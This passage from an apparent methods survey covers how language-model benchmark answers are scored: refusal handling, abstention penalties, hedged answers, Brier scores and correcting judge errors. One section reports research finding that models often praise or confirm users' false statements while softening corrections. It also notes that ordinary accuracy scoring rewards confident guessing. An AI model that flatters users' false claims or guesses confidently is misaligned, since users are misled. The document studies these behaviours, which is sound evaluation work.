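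A language model may be no better than a phrase search at detecting refusals. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) used both a phrase search and a judge model with 4 billion parameters. Three people reviewed 500 replies that the judge had labelled as refusals, and the majority disagreed with the label on 136. A rule-based check that closely matched the reviewers' decisions suggested that 36.5% of the judge's refusal labels in the full dataset were wrong.

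### Removing refusals from the results

Evaluators often remove the refusals they identify, so two models can end up scored on different questions. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five models to write in a warmer style and compared their errors before and after. They first identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't", "as an AI" and "I do not have", and then used GPT-4o to grade the answers. They also counted claims of ignorance as refusals.

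On medical questions, trivia and common misconceptions, they removed these replies from the analysis, but on prompts about disinformation, they counted them as correct. Declining to repeat a conspiracy theory is a reasonable outcome, but it does not show that the model can identify the theory as false. The phrase search could also count an endorsement of a conspiracy theory as correct, such as "I can't prove it, but Hitler probably escaped to Argentina", which contains a listed phrase.

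The removals had the largest effect on the Llama models' results for MedQA, a set of medical questions. Out of 14,000 replies each, the original Llama-70B gave 633 refusals and the warm version gave 50. A version trained to write in a colder style gave 710. After the removals, the warm model's results still included at least 583 replies to prompts that the original had refused. If those prompts were unusually difficult, the warm model would have a higher error rate even if it did equally well on the prompts that both models answered.

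The additional replies cannot explain the study's main result, because they make up less than 5% of the warm model's total and so could raise its error rate by less than five percentage points. Across all five models, error rates on MedQA rose by an average of 8.6 points, and refusals changed little for three of the models. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran paired tests, which compare answers to identical prompts. The removals are a more serious problem for the overall error rates of the two Llama models, since the smaller one's refusals also fell, from 708 to 56.

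Evaluators can show how much removing refusals affects a score by also reporting the score with refusals included. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) excluded invalid and refused replies from its main results but also reported results that counted them as failures, because such replies may not occur at random. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting refusal rates for each group and keeping a separate category for replies that begin with a disclaimer and then answer.

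### Sending unclear replies to a second model

In *M-GATE*, a benchmark of language proficiency, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) asked models whether sentences in 30 languages contained any grammar or spelling errors. If a reply begins with "yes" or "no", the software accepts that answer. Otherwise, it sends the reply to Claude Haiku 4.5, which decides whether it means yes or no. Haiku receives only the reply, so its own judgment of the sentence cannot influence the decision.

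Fewer than 2% of replies needed this second step. Burkert and colleagues checked about 50 of them in each language and found no mistakes. If those cases were typical, the error rate is probably below 0.2%.

Haiku classified more than 99.97% of all replies, and the rest were empty. Burkert and colleagues counted the empty replies as incorrect, so an empty reply becomes a "no" if the sentence contains an error and a "yes" if it does not. Every model is therefore scored on the same questions.

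M-GATE's instructions to Haiku allow only "yes" or "no", with no label for a refusal. That probably matters little for grammar questions, which models seldom have a reason to refuse. In a fact-verification test with claims about politics or medicine, the model classifying the answers would need a third label, because it might otherwise classify "I can't comment on that" as "no".

### Three-way grading

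SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, keeps missing answers separate from wrong ones. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, had a ChatGPT model compare each reply with the reference answer and give it one of three grades:

| Grade | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Correct | The reply contains the full reference answer and nothing that contradicts it |
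| Incorrect | The reply contradicts the reference answer, even with a hedge |
| Not attempted | The reply does not give the full reference answer but does not contradict it |

The correct answer to one question, about which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, is Wout Weghorst. A reply that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too counts as "incorrect", while one that tells the user to search the internet counts as "not attempted". Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the grader on two.

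"Not attempted" covers both refusals and abstentions, so separating them requires a fourth grade. On FEVER, the grader would also need an instruction to treat NEI as an answer. Otherwise, it might grade "The passage doesn't settle this" as not attempted, even when NEI is the reference label.

Grading unattempted questions separately shows differences that accuracy alone does not. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28.9%. But GPT-4o attempted almost every question and got 60.8% of all questions wrong, while Claude left 35.0% unattempted and got 36.1% wrong. Claude was more accurate than GPT-4o on the questions it attempted.

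Wei and colleagues combine accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted questions in an F-score, the harmonic mean of the two. With C correct answers, A attempts and N questions, the F-score is 2C/(A + N).

`F = 2C / (N + A)`

A guess adds one attempt and, if right, one correct answer. It raises the expected F-score if its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. GPT-4o's F-score was 38.4%, so any guess with more than about a 19% chance of being right would raise its expected score. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score can reward guessing and suggest subtracting points for wrong answers as an alternative.

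### Penalties for wrong answers

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that ordinary scoring encourages models to state falsehoods with confidence. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, guessing never lowers the score. On a balanced yes/no test, a coin toss earns half a point per question on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

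The arithmetic is sound, but it does not show how much benchmark scoring has influenced the models. That depends on how closely developers tailor training to such tests, which the paper does not measure.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold, t. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t).

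`expected score = p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)`

This is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points.

| Chance of being right | Expected score without a penalty | Expected score with t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 − 0.50 × 3 = −1.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 − 0.10 × 3 = 0.60 |

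The 2025 paper mistakenly gives this penalty as 2 points, which would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above two thirds.

Later papers use the same rule on different scales. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and zero for an abstention. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) describes a 2026 version of Kalai and colleagues' proposal that gives one point for a correct answer, zero for a wrong one and t for an abstention. Under all three versions, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds t.

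In a yes/no test, t must be above 0.5 to discourage guessing, because a model that picks the answer it considers likelier always estimates at least an even chance of being right. With t = 0.5, the penalty for a wrong answer is one point, so a coin toss has an expected score of zero, the same as abstaining.

### Benchmarks that penalise wrong answers

AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 factual questions, deducts one point for each wrong answer and tells models that abstaining is better than answering wrongly. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) report in *AA-Omniscience* that only three of 36 models scored above zero at launch. A model that abstained on every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues consider this weakness unlikely to matter in practice, because every model attempted at least 42% of the questions. The FEVER score has a similar weakness with programs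 that always answer NEI.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applies a larger penalty to products that retrieve documents before answering. A wrong answer loses four points, so answering is worthwhile only at a confidence of 80% or more. The prompts don't mention the penalty, because the test is meant to measure how often the products abstain by default.

Kalai and colleagues object to unstated penalties for wrong answers because the best model then depends on the penalty the evaluator chooses. On SimpleQA, for example, GPT-4o scores higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet without a penalty, but with a one-point penalty, GPT-4o scores −22.6 per 100 questions and Claude scores −7.2. Any penalty above about 0.38 points would put Claude ahead.

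Stating the threshold, t, only helps if models act on it. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At t = 0.75, all 12 scored worse than they would have by always abstaining. Telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased the rate further, but it fell by 0.8 percentage points, so the models were responding to the option to abstain rather than to the threshold.

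Moon's results may not apply to larger models. Moon reports that in Kalai and colleagues' 2026 tests, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored worse than they would have by always abstaining. A stated penalty can lead a model to abstain, but the model also needs a reliable estimate of its chance of being right.

Another objection is that correct, incorrect and "I don't know" are too few categories. Kalai and colleagues accept that a model can also express uncertainty by hedging, omitting details or asking clarifying questions, but they argue that three categories are still better than two.

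Penalties also magnify scoring errors. With t = 0.75, a model loses four points when the scorer mistakes a correct answer for a wrong one, instead of one under ordinary accuracy. It loses three points when the scorer mistakes an abstention for a wrong answer, instead of none. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* requires abstentions to read exactly "IDK" and checks answers by exact match, so a strict reading of its rules would penalise "I don't know" as a wrong answer.

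Moon compared two graders on 240 replies with hand-checked labels. A language model agreed with the labels on 97.1% of the replies. The other grader, which looked for accepted answers and for abstention phrases in the first sentence, agreed on 83.8%.

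## Hedged answers to false statements

Unlike a refusal or an abstention, a hedged answer leans towards a verdict that the scorer can extract. But the same sentence can also contain words of doubt, politeness or agreement, and a rule that matches single words may pick up any of them. Two studies from late 2026 measured how often models soften their corrections and whether their hedged answers are more often wrong.

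### How models respond to false statements

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examines replies from seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. The researchers turned each of 179 multiple-choice items from a translated version of MMLU into one true statement, using the correct option, and three false ones, using the wrong options. This produced 895 true and 2,685 false statements across the five languages.

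One prompt was "Is the following statement true?" In the others, the user took the statement for granted and asked for something else. A student preparing for an exam wanted search terms related to it, or a professor wanted academic papers. Some versions also attributed the statement to a source, such as a textbook or a friend.

The study sorts the phrases that comment on the user's statement into four types.

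| Type | What the phrase does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit refutation | Directly calls the statement false or in need of correction | "is false" |
| Indirect pushback | Questions the statement by softening, qualifying or contrasting | "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification" |
| Praise | Compliments the statement | "excellent and insightful" |
| Confirmation | Treats the statement as true, at least in part | "validates your finding" |

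A language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, labelled the phrases and was least reliable on indirect pushback. In English, its kappa with two human annotators was 0.69 and 0.66 for indirect pushback, compared with 0.86 and 0.79 for explicit refutation. The labels also leave out replies that state the correct fact without commenting on the user's version, so the study may understate how often models contradict false statements.

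Of the replies to the information-seeking prompts, 65.3% pushed back, and 29.4% contained both pushback and affirmation (praise or confirmation). About 45% of the replies that pushed back therefore also affirmed the statement. Gemini 2.5 Pro combined the two in 60.1% of its replies to these prompts. Most models tended to put the affirmation first, and typically fewer than half of the replies that pushed back explicitly refuted the statement.

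The direct question is much closer to FEVER, and it produced clearer replies. Models generally pushed back more often, refuted more explicitly, and gave less praise and confirmation. When a reply mixed affirmation with refutation, most models were less likely to put the affirmation first. The paper shows these differences in charts and gives no overall rate for the direct question. The 29.4% figure should not be applied to a benchmark that asks about each claim directly, but it is relevant to tests that place a false claim inside another request.

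The researchers also tried starting the model's reply with "Wait a minute". This made models push back more on the information-seeking prompts, in some cases as much as on the direct question, but it sometimes made them push back against true statements too.

### A mixed reply under string matching

Suppose a model responds to the claim "Fiji's largest island is Kauai" with "Yes, this is a good starting point, but the accurate answer is actually Viti Levu." Under the instructions in *Pushback in a Haystack*, "a good starting point" is confirmation and "the accurate answer is actually" is indirect pushback. This example is only an illustration, because the study did not test string matching.

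| Scorer | Verdict recorded | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| First-word rule | Supported | The reply begins with "Yes" |
| Keyword rule that looks for "true", "correct" and "accurate", or "false", "incorrect" and "inaccurate" | Supported | "Accurate" is the only listed word in the reply |
| Human reader | Refuted | The reply names a different island as the answer |

The two rules agree and are both wrong, so an evaluator can't validate one simple rule by comparing it with another. If affirmation usually comes first, a first-word rule will also tend to err in one direction, recording rejections of false claims as "supported". Asking for the verdict on a separate final line avoids the problem if the model follows the format.

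### How readers understood the replies

The researchers then showed replies to 300 crowdworkers, 100 each for English, German and Chinese. Each person read five replies to the student's prompt, all about false statements, and rated each statement's accuracy before and after reading the reply. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of reply: explicit refutation, indirect pushback, affirmation followed by indirect pushback, or affirmation alone.

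After explicit refutation, English speakers rated the false statement somewhat or very inaccurate 46.7% of the time, and German speakers did so 43.8% of the time. After indirect pushback, the figures were only 28.7% and 28.6%. Explicit refutation was the only kind of reply that reliably made these two groups' ratings more accurate. Among Chinese speakers, only affirmation followed by indirect pushback had a significant effect, which the researchers had not expected.

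The percentages are low partly because of the task. Participants had to pick useful search terms, and nobody told them to look for a correction. Replies to information-seeking prompts averaged 46.7 lines, of which only two or three contained pushback. The statements were also difficult because the researchers chose ones that at least one model had failed to reject when asked directly.

A person scoring a benchmark has an easier job because they know to look for a verdict. The study's own English annotators, who also knew this, reached a kappa of 0.82 with each other. The crowdworker results are therefore weak evidence about how accurately people can score hedged replies, but they suggest that two replies with the same verdict can differ greatly in how well they inform a user. Label accuracy does not measure this difference, so an evaluator could report the share of explicit refutations separately.

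### Whether hedged answers are more often wrong

Counting hedges as errors or abstentions might be reasonable if models hedged mainly when they were wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once without a key detail. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

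The prompts did not ask for a confidence level. Two raters classified each answer's wording as hedged ("I think", "might"), assertive ("definitely") or qualified. The qualified category included answers with "likely" or "generally", but also plain statements with no sign of doubt.

Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% compared with 40.2%), but most wrong answers were not hedged. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones.

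Sadi and colleagues summarise this with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer is worded more doubtfully than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. The models' wording scored 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The published percentages imply the following counts for the 1,169 questions that the models attempted to answer.

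| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 72 | 128 |
| Not hedged | 579 | 390 |

These counts show how much the treatment of hedges can change a score.

`accuracy with hedged answers scored on their content = 651 / 1,169 = 55.7%`

`accuracy with hedges counted as errors = 579 / 1,169 = 49.5%`

`accuracy with hedges left out as abstentions = 579 / 969 = 59.8%`

Counting hedged answers as errors marks 72 correct answers as wrong. Excluding hedged answers omits 128 wrong ones and makes the models look more accurate than they were. Neither rule affects the 390 unhedged errors. The effect of each rule would probably also differ between models, since the share of wrong answers without a hedge ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super.

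On the complete questions, models hedged 22.3% of wrong answers and 8.2% of correct ones, so the incomplete questions do not explain the weak signal. The broad "qualified" category is a more serious limitation, because some answers counted as unhedged contained mild hedges such as "likely". The study also used open questions, and models may hedge differently when they judge a claim.

Human raters also need a precise definition of a hedge. The two raters' kappa for wording rose from 0.498 to 1.0 after they reread the definitions and rescored the answers. Raters can also agree on wrong labels. Their kappa for correctness was 0.853, but both had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers. Sadi and colleagues later reclassified 247 replies as abstentions.

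*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) found a closer link between hedges and accuracy in a system that separates what a model recalls from what a document states. But the system used no hedge word in 67% of its answers when built on Qwen and in 29% when built on Llama, so a scorer that relied on hedges could not assess those answers.

### Credit for "probably not"

SimpleQA's grader ignores hedges and scores only the answer, and the grading prompt in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) uses the same rule. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) treats replies such as "I don't know, but it usually depends on X" as claims, on the principle that "a hedge does not cancel a claim".

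This policy needs a limit because a model could hedge by listing several possible answers. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised version of SimpleQA, scores only the answer that the model presents as more likely, and marks the reply "not attempted" if the model doesn't favor one. In a yes/no test, "It could be true or false" would count as an abstention and "Probably not" as "no".

A scorer that gives hedged answers full credit would mark "Probably not" correct for a refuted FEVER claim and incorrect for a supported one. If it credited correct hedges but did not count wrong ones as errors, a model could raise its score by hedging every answer.

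Hedged answers are hard to score when the claim is labelled "not enough info" (NEI), as with "Shakira is Canadian". "Probably not, she is Colombian" is arguably a better response than a flat "No", but it still leans towards "refuted". Converting every hedge to NEI would mark this reply correct, but it would also mark "Probably" correct and reject hedged answers to supported or refuted claims even when they lean the right way. An evaluator who wants a verdict on the evidence should offer NEI as an answer in the prompt instead of inferring it from hedging.

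Giving hedged answers no credit is easier to defend if a program needs a definite label, although a separate formatting score would cover that requirement. Under a no-credit rule, a model could improve its score by writing "No" instead of "Probably not", without learning anything new.

Partial credit for hedged answers has the same flaw if it applies only to correct answers. Suppose a plain correct answer earns one point, a hedged correct answer earns half a point and any wrong answer earns nothing. A model with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.60 without the hedge and 0.30 with it. Dropping the hedge doubles the expected score at any level of confidence. To make honest hedging worthwhile, the scorer must also penalise a hedged error less than a plain one.

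*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) describes a judge that gives half a point for content that is right but imprecise, such as the correct genus without the species, and penalizes contradictions more than omissions. An uncertain answer can still be precise, so this scheme does not settle how to score "Probably not".

A graded scale can also lose its value if the evaluator converts its scores to "true" and "false". *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test built around common misconceptions, gives qualified answers intermediate scores, such as 0.9 for "mostly true", and also reports the share of answers counted as true with a cut-off of 0.5. The smallest UnifiedQA model had a lower average score than GPT-3 with a chat-style prompt, 0.408 against 0.467, but a higher share of true answers, 58.0% against 47.5%. The cut-off reversed the two models' ranking, though hedges may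 not be the cause, because the scale covers more than hedging.

For label accuracy, the most sensible policy is to give a hedged answer full credit if it favors the correct verdict, because that is all a fixed label can test. The evaluator can report the share of hedged answers alongside accuracy. Measuring whether the model expressed the right amount of doubt requires a different kind of score.

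### Scoring stated probabilities

A scorer could convert each hedge into a probability, but people disagree about what hedges mean. Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), describes a US intelligence estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 "a serious possibility". Kent asked the board members who had approved the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

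Kent, who worked for the CIA, later proposed a scale that set "probably not" at about 30%, give or take 10 points. A survey in the University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words* gives a range of 15% to 30% for the same phrase. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined earlier studies into a table of 115 expressions, in which "not likely" stands for 21% and "I think it's" for 63%.

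These human values do not always fit the way models use the same words. Duan and colleagues used the values to predict which answers were wrong, and did better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset but worse than chance for GPT-4o on GSM8K. They then fitted new values to the models' own answers, but this requires answers already known to be right or wrong.

Using a language model to interpret the hedges would introduce further differences. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to assign probabilities to 11 expressions. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people but tended to give higher values, averaging about 51% for "possible", compared with 37% for people. Petridis and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models assigned a higher probability to the same expression when it accompanied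 a statement they treated as true. A judge model's interpretation of a hedge could therefore depend on whether it treats the claim as true.

Asking for the number directly is simpler, for example with "What is the probability, from 0 to 100, that this claim is true?" Evaluators often score the answers with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome.

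`Brier score = average of (p − o)²`

Here, p is the stated probability that the claim is true, on a scale from 0 to 1, and o is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. If a model means 30% by "Probably not" and the claim is false, its score on that claim is:

`(0.30 − 0)² = 0.09`

The next table compares this with other answers.

| Stated probability that the claim is true | Score if the claim is false | Score if the claim is true |
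|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 0.56 | 0.06 |

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes that a forecaster who always answers 50% will score 0.25, a useful baseline. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that honest probabilities give the best (lowest) expected score. If a model's real estimate is 30%, its expected score is 0.21 if it states 30%, 0.25 if it states 50% and 0.30 if it states 0%. Exaggerating its confidence makes the expected score worse, whereas under the half-point scheme it was always the better strategy.

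The evaluator still has to parse the confidence number and handle replies without one. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which uses questions with four options, treats a refusal or an unreadable reply as a random choice made with 25% confidence. Excluding these replies would favour models that refuse the hardest questions. On a yes/no test, the equivalent confidence is 50%. The prompt should also define both ends of the scale, because Petridis and colleagues found in early tests that models sometimes reversed it.

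FEVER's third label requires a further change. A probability of 50% that a claim is true is not the same as NEI, since a model can be certain that the evidence doesn't settle the question. The evaluator can instead ask for a probability for each label and add up the three squared differences. If a model gives 10% to "supported", 70% to "refuted" and 20% to NEI, and the reference label is "refuted", the calculation is:

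`(0.10 − 0)² + (0.70 − 1)² + (0.20 − 0)² = 0.14`

Brier scores are sensitive to faulty labels, because a model that confidently gives the right answer to a mislabelled claim receives nearly the worst possible score on it. They also combine the accuracy of the verdicts with the calibration of the model's confidence, so the evaluator should still report label accuracy separately.

A good Brier score does not show that a model's ordinary replies convey the right amount of doubt, because users usually see words instead of probabilities. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) represent the confidence a reply conveys as a range of possible readings, since people may interpret the same hedge differently. A single stated probability leaves out that disagreement.

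## How misread answers change accuracy and error rates

Most published results give an overall accuracy and few individual replies, so readers can't see how many answers the scorer misread. The effect of these misreadings on the overall accuracy depends on the scorer's sensitivity (Se), the share of correct answers it marks correct, and its specificity (Sp), the share of wrong answers it marks wrong. An answer counts as correct here if a careful reader would say it gives the same verdict as the reference label.

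### From true accuracy to measured accuracy

Suppose a model answers a share p of the claims correctly. If the scorer credits a share Se of the correct answers and a share 1 − Sp of the wrong ones, it credits Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p) of all answers.

`measured accuracy = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)`

If model B answers 850 of 1,000 claims correctly and the scorer has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, the scorer credits 765 of the 850 correct answers and 3 of the 150 wrong ones, so measured accuracy is 76.8%. The measured error rate is 23.2% instead of 15%, and 85 of the 232 answers marked wrong are correct.

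A perfect model would score Se, the scorer's sensitivity, so sensitivity caps the score of every good model. As a model improves, the scorer's mistakes make up a larger share of its measured error rate. If a model is right 98% of the time and the scorer has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98, about 71% of the answers marked wrong are right.

A scorer can also raise measured accuracy by marking wrong answers correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that these mistakes and the opposite kind, marking correct answers wrong, cancel out at one particular level of true accuracy.

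`break-even accuracy = (1 − Sp) / ((1 − Se) + (1 − Sp))`

The scorer overstates the accuracy of models below the break-even point and understates the accuracy of those above it. In the example where sensitivity (Se) is 0.9 and specificity (Sp) is 0.7, the break-even point is 75%, so a model with a true accuracy of 30% would score 48%, and one with 90% would score 84%. For model B's scorer, the break-even point is only 17%. A strict matching rule usually resembles model B's scorer because few wrong answers match by accident, so it understates the accuracy of nearly any usable model.

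### Recovering the true accuracy

Solving the formula for p gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

`p = (measured accuracy + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)`

For model B, the formula gives (0.768 − 0.02) / 0.88 = 0.85. The papers that apply it to language models mostly study judge models, but the arithmetic is the same for string matching.

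The denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for one that credits wrong answers as often as correct ones. At 0, the formula fails because the measured accuracy is the same whatever the model's true accuracy. For example, a scorer that marks every answer correct always gives 100%. The formula is also unreliable when J is small. With a J of 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the measured accuracy becomes ten points in the estimate.

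*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states the usual condition that the judge must do better than random guessing. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) requires only that J is not zero. The algebra also works when J is negative, but such a scorer credits wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones, and an evaluator should repair it instead of correcting its results.

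The correction can also fail if Se and Sp come from a different set of questions, as Jayakumar and Thilak's counts for LLaVA-1.5 on POPE show. If we treat the eight-token readout as the model's real answers, the faulty two-token readout had a sensitivity of 0.735 and a specificity of 0.480 on the adversarial split. On the random split, it gave an accuracy of 81.7%, when the real accuracy was 88.3%. Correcting the 81.7% with the adversarial values gives an impossible 138%. The values didn't carry over because the readout misread only "no" answers, so its sensitivity and specificity depended on how the model's correct and wrong answers were divided between "yes" and "no".

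A measured failure rate of zero is also hard to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) discusses a judge model that flagged no failures in a batch of a transaction agent's work. The agent may have made no mistakes, or the judge may have missed them all. An evaluator cannot put an upper limit on the failure rate without knowing the judge's sensitivity, and measuring that sensitivity requires people to check some of the work.

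### How unequal misreading reverses a ranking

Now compare model B with a weaker model, A, whose answers follow the expected format more closely.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 80% | 85% |
| Sensitivity | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Correct answers credited, per 1,000 claims | 792 | 765 |
| Wrong answers credited, per 1,000 claims | 4 | 3 |
| Measured accuracy | 79.6% | 76.8% |
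| True error rate | 20% | 15% |
| Measured error rate | 20.4% | 23.2% |

Model B is five points more accurate than Model A but scores 2.8 points lower. Testing more claims would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

If the scorer misread both models equally, the order would be right. Subtracting one model's formula from the other's leaves a simple result.

`measured difference = (Se + Sp − 1) × true difference`

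If sensitivity were 0.90 for both models, model A would score 72.4% and model B 76.8%. Both scores would be too low, but the gap would shrink only from 5.0 points to 4.4. Misreading both models' answers at the same rates can hide a small difference between them, but it cannot reverse the difference as long as J is positive. If the rates differ, model B scores below model A once its sensitivity drops below about 0.933, which is less than 0.06 below model A's.

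Real models can differ much more in how far string matching lowers their scores. In tests by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, it lowered Qwen-3 32B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 23.8 points but left Gemma-3 4B's almost unchanged, and Gemma rose about six places in the ranking.

Judge models can cause the same reversal. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on the biology questions in MMLU-Pro. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but Mistral Large, as judge, scored it 12.7 points below Qwen, and a second judge scored it 11.5 points below. Mistral Large's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, so its marks barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

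A keyword rule may also misread some models more often than others because they mix correction with affirmation more often. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, Gemini 2.5 Pro did this about twice as often as the average model when replying to information-seeking prompts. Nobody has measured what share of these mixed replies a keyword rule misreads, but if it were half, the rule would misread about 15% of the average model's replies and 30% of Gemini's.

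### How refusals change the score

The formula assumes that every reply is either correct or wrong. Refusals and unparsed answers are neither, so their effect depends on how the evaluator counts them. Suppose a model receives 1,000 claims, half true and half false. It answers 700 correctly and 100 wrongly, and refuses the other 200.

| Policy | Accuracy | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count refusals as errors | 700 / 1,000 = 70% | 30% |
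| Report refusals separately | 70% | 10%, with 20% unanswered |
| Leave refusals out | 700 / 800 = 87.5% | 12.5% |
| Read refusals as "no", with half on false claims | 800 / 1,000 = 80% | 20% |
| Read refusals as "no", with all on false claims | 900 / 1,000 = 90% | 10% |
| Read refusals as "no", with all on true claims | 700 / 1,000 = 70% | 30% |

The error rate can triple without any change in the replies. The policies also measure different things. The 87.5% is how often the model is right when it answers, while the 70% is how often a user gets a correct answer. Reading refusals as "no" measures neither. A model that refuses mainly on conspiracy theories would score higher under that policy because most of those claims are false.

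According to *ABCD*, evaluators normally pick a random option when they can't extract an answer to a multiple-choice question. On the yes/no test above, random picks for the 200 refusals would give an average accuracy of 80%, usually between 78.6% and 81.4%. *ABCD* instead chooses the option most similar to the last sentence of the reply, which at least uses something the model wrote.

Other evaluators leave such replies out. Ibrahim and colleagues removed refusals from three of their four tasks, and the UK AISI's Inspect excludes an item if it cannot read the judge model's grade. Mallari and colleagues compared three outputs ("yes", "no" and "refuse") with reference labels that were only "yes" or "no", so a refusal could never be correct, and they reported the refusal rate separately. In their tests with photographs, GPT-4o refused the vast majority of prompts until they added a system prompt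 that cast it as a judge, so without that prompt its score would have depended mostly on how refusals were counted.

A better extraction rule reduces the problem. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) look first for a boxed answer, then for phrases such as "The answer is", then for code blocks, and finally apply rules specific to each task. They report that this succeeds on 98.7% of replies. If the other 1.3% were unparsed, the way they were scored could change overall accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points.

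### Limits that hold under any policy

With C correct answers, U unparsed answers and N claims, accuracy lies between C/N, if every unparsed answer is wrong, and (C + U)/N, if every one is correct.

`C / N ≤ accuracy ≤ (C + U) / N`

In the example, the range is 70% to 90%. Leaving out the unparsed answers always gives a figure within the range. If an evaluator reports C, U and N, readers can apply whichever policy they prefer.

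The range can show whether a comparison depends on the policy. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, one search procedure planned its searches in steps and used each answer in the next query. It got 48 of the 93 FEVER 2.0 claims right and had 27 operational failures. A single search got 69 right and had 3 operational failures.

| Procedure | Failures counted as wrong | Failures left out | Highest possible accuracy |
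|---|---|---|---|
| Planned steps | 51.6% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Single search | 74.2% | 76.7% | 77.4% |

The gap is 22.6 points under one policy and 4.0 under another, and the ranges overlap. The researchers counted failures as wrong, which is reasonable for a system that someone has to use, but the low score mostly reflects unreliable operation rather than bad verdicts. Across all three datasets and the three versions of this procedure, 154 tasks failed during planning. The model still returned a verdict in every one, but those verdicts did not affect the score.

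The range can also be so wide that the score is almost uninformative. Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.0% on FEVER in Wu and Cardie's tests, which suggests that it gave valid labels for about 6% of the claims. If so, its accuracy could have been anywhere from 2% to about 96%.

These limits account only for unparsed answers, not for those the scorer found but misread. For example, Gemma-3 27B's losses on context extraction came almost entirely from failed comparisons, so its range would have been extremely narrow and far too low.

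### Correcting a score with hand-labelled replies

To estimate the effect of misread answers, someone has to read a sample of replies, which should include both replies the scorer accepted and replies it rejected. The reader marks each reply correct or wrong. The evaluator then calculates Se from the correct replies and Sp from the wrong ones, and applies the Rogan–Gladen formula.

Outside fact verification, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to classify 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers as similar or not. On 164 hand-labelled pairs, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs (a sensitivity of 0.871) and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (a specificity of 0.968). The researchers then corrected the share of similar pairs.

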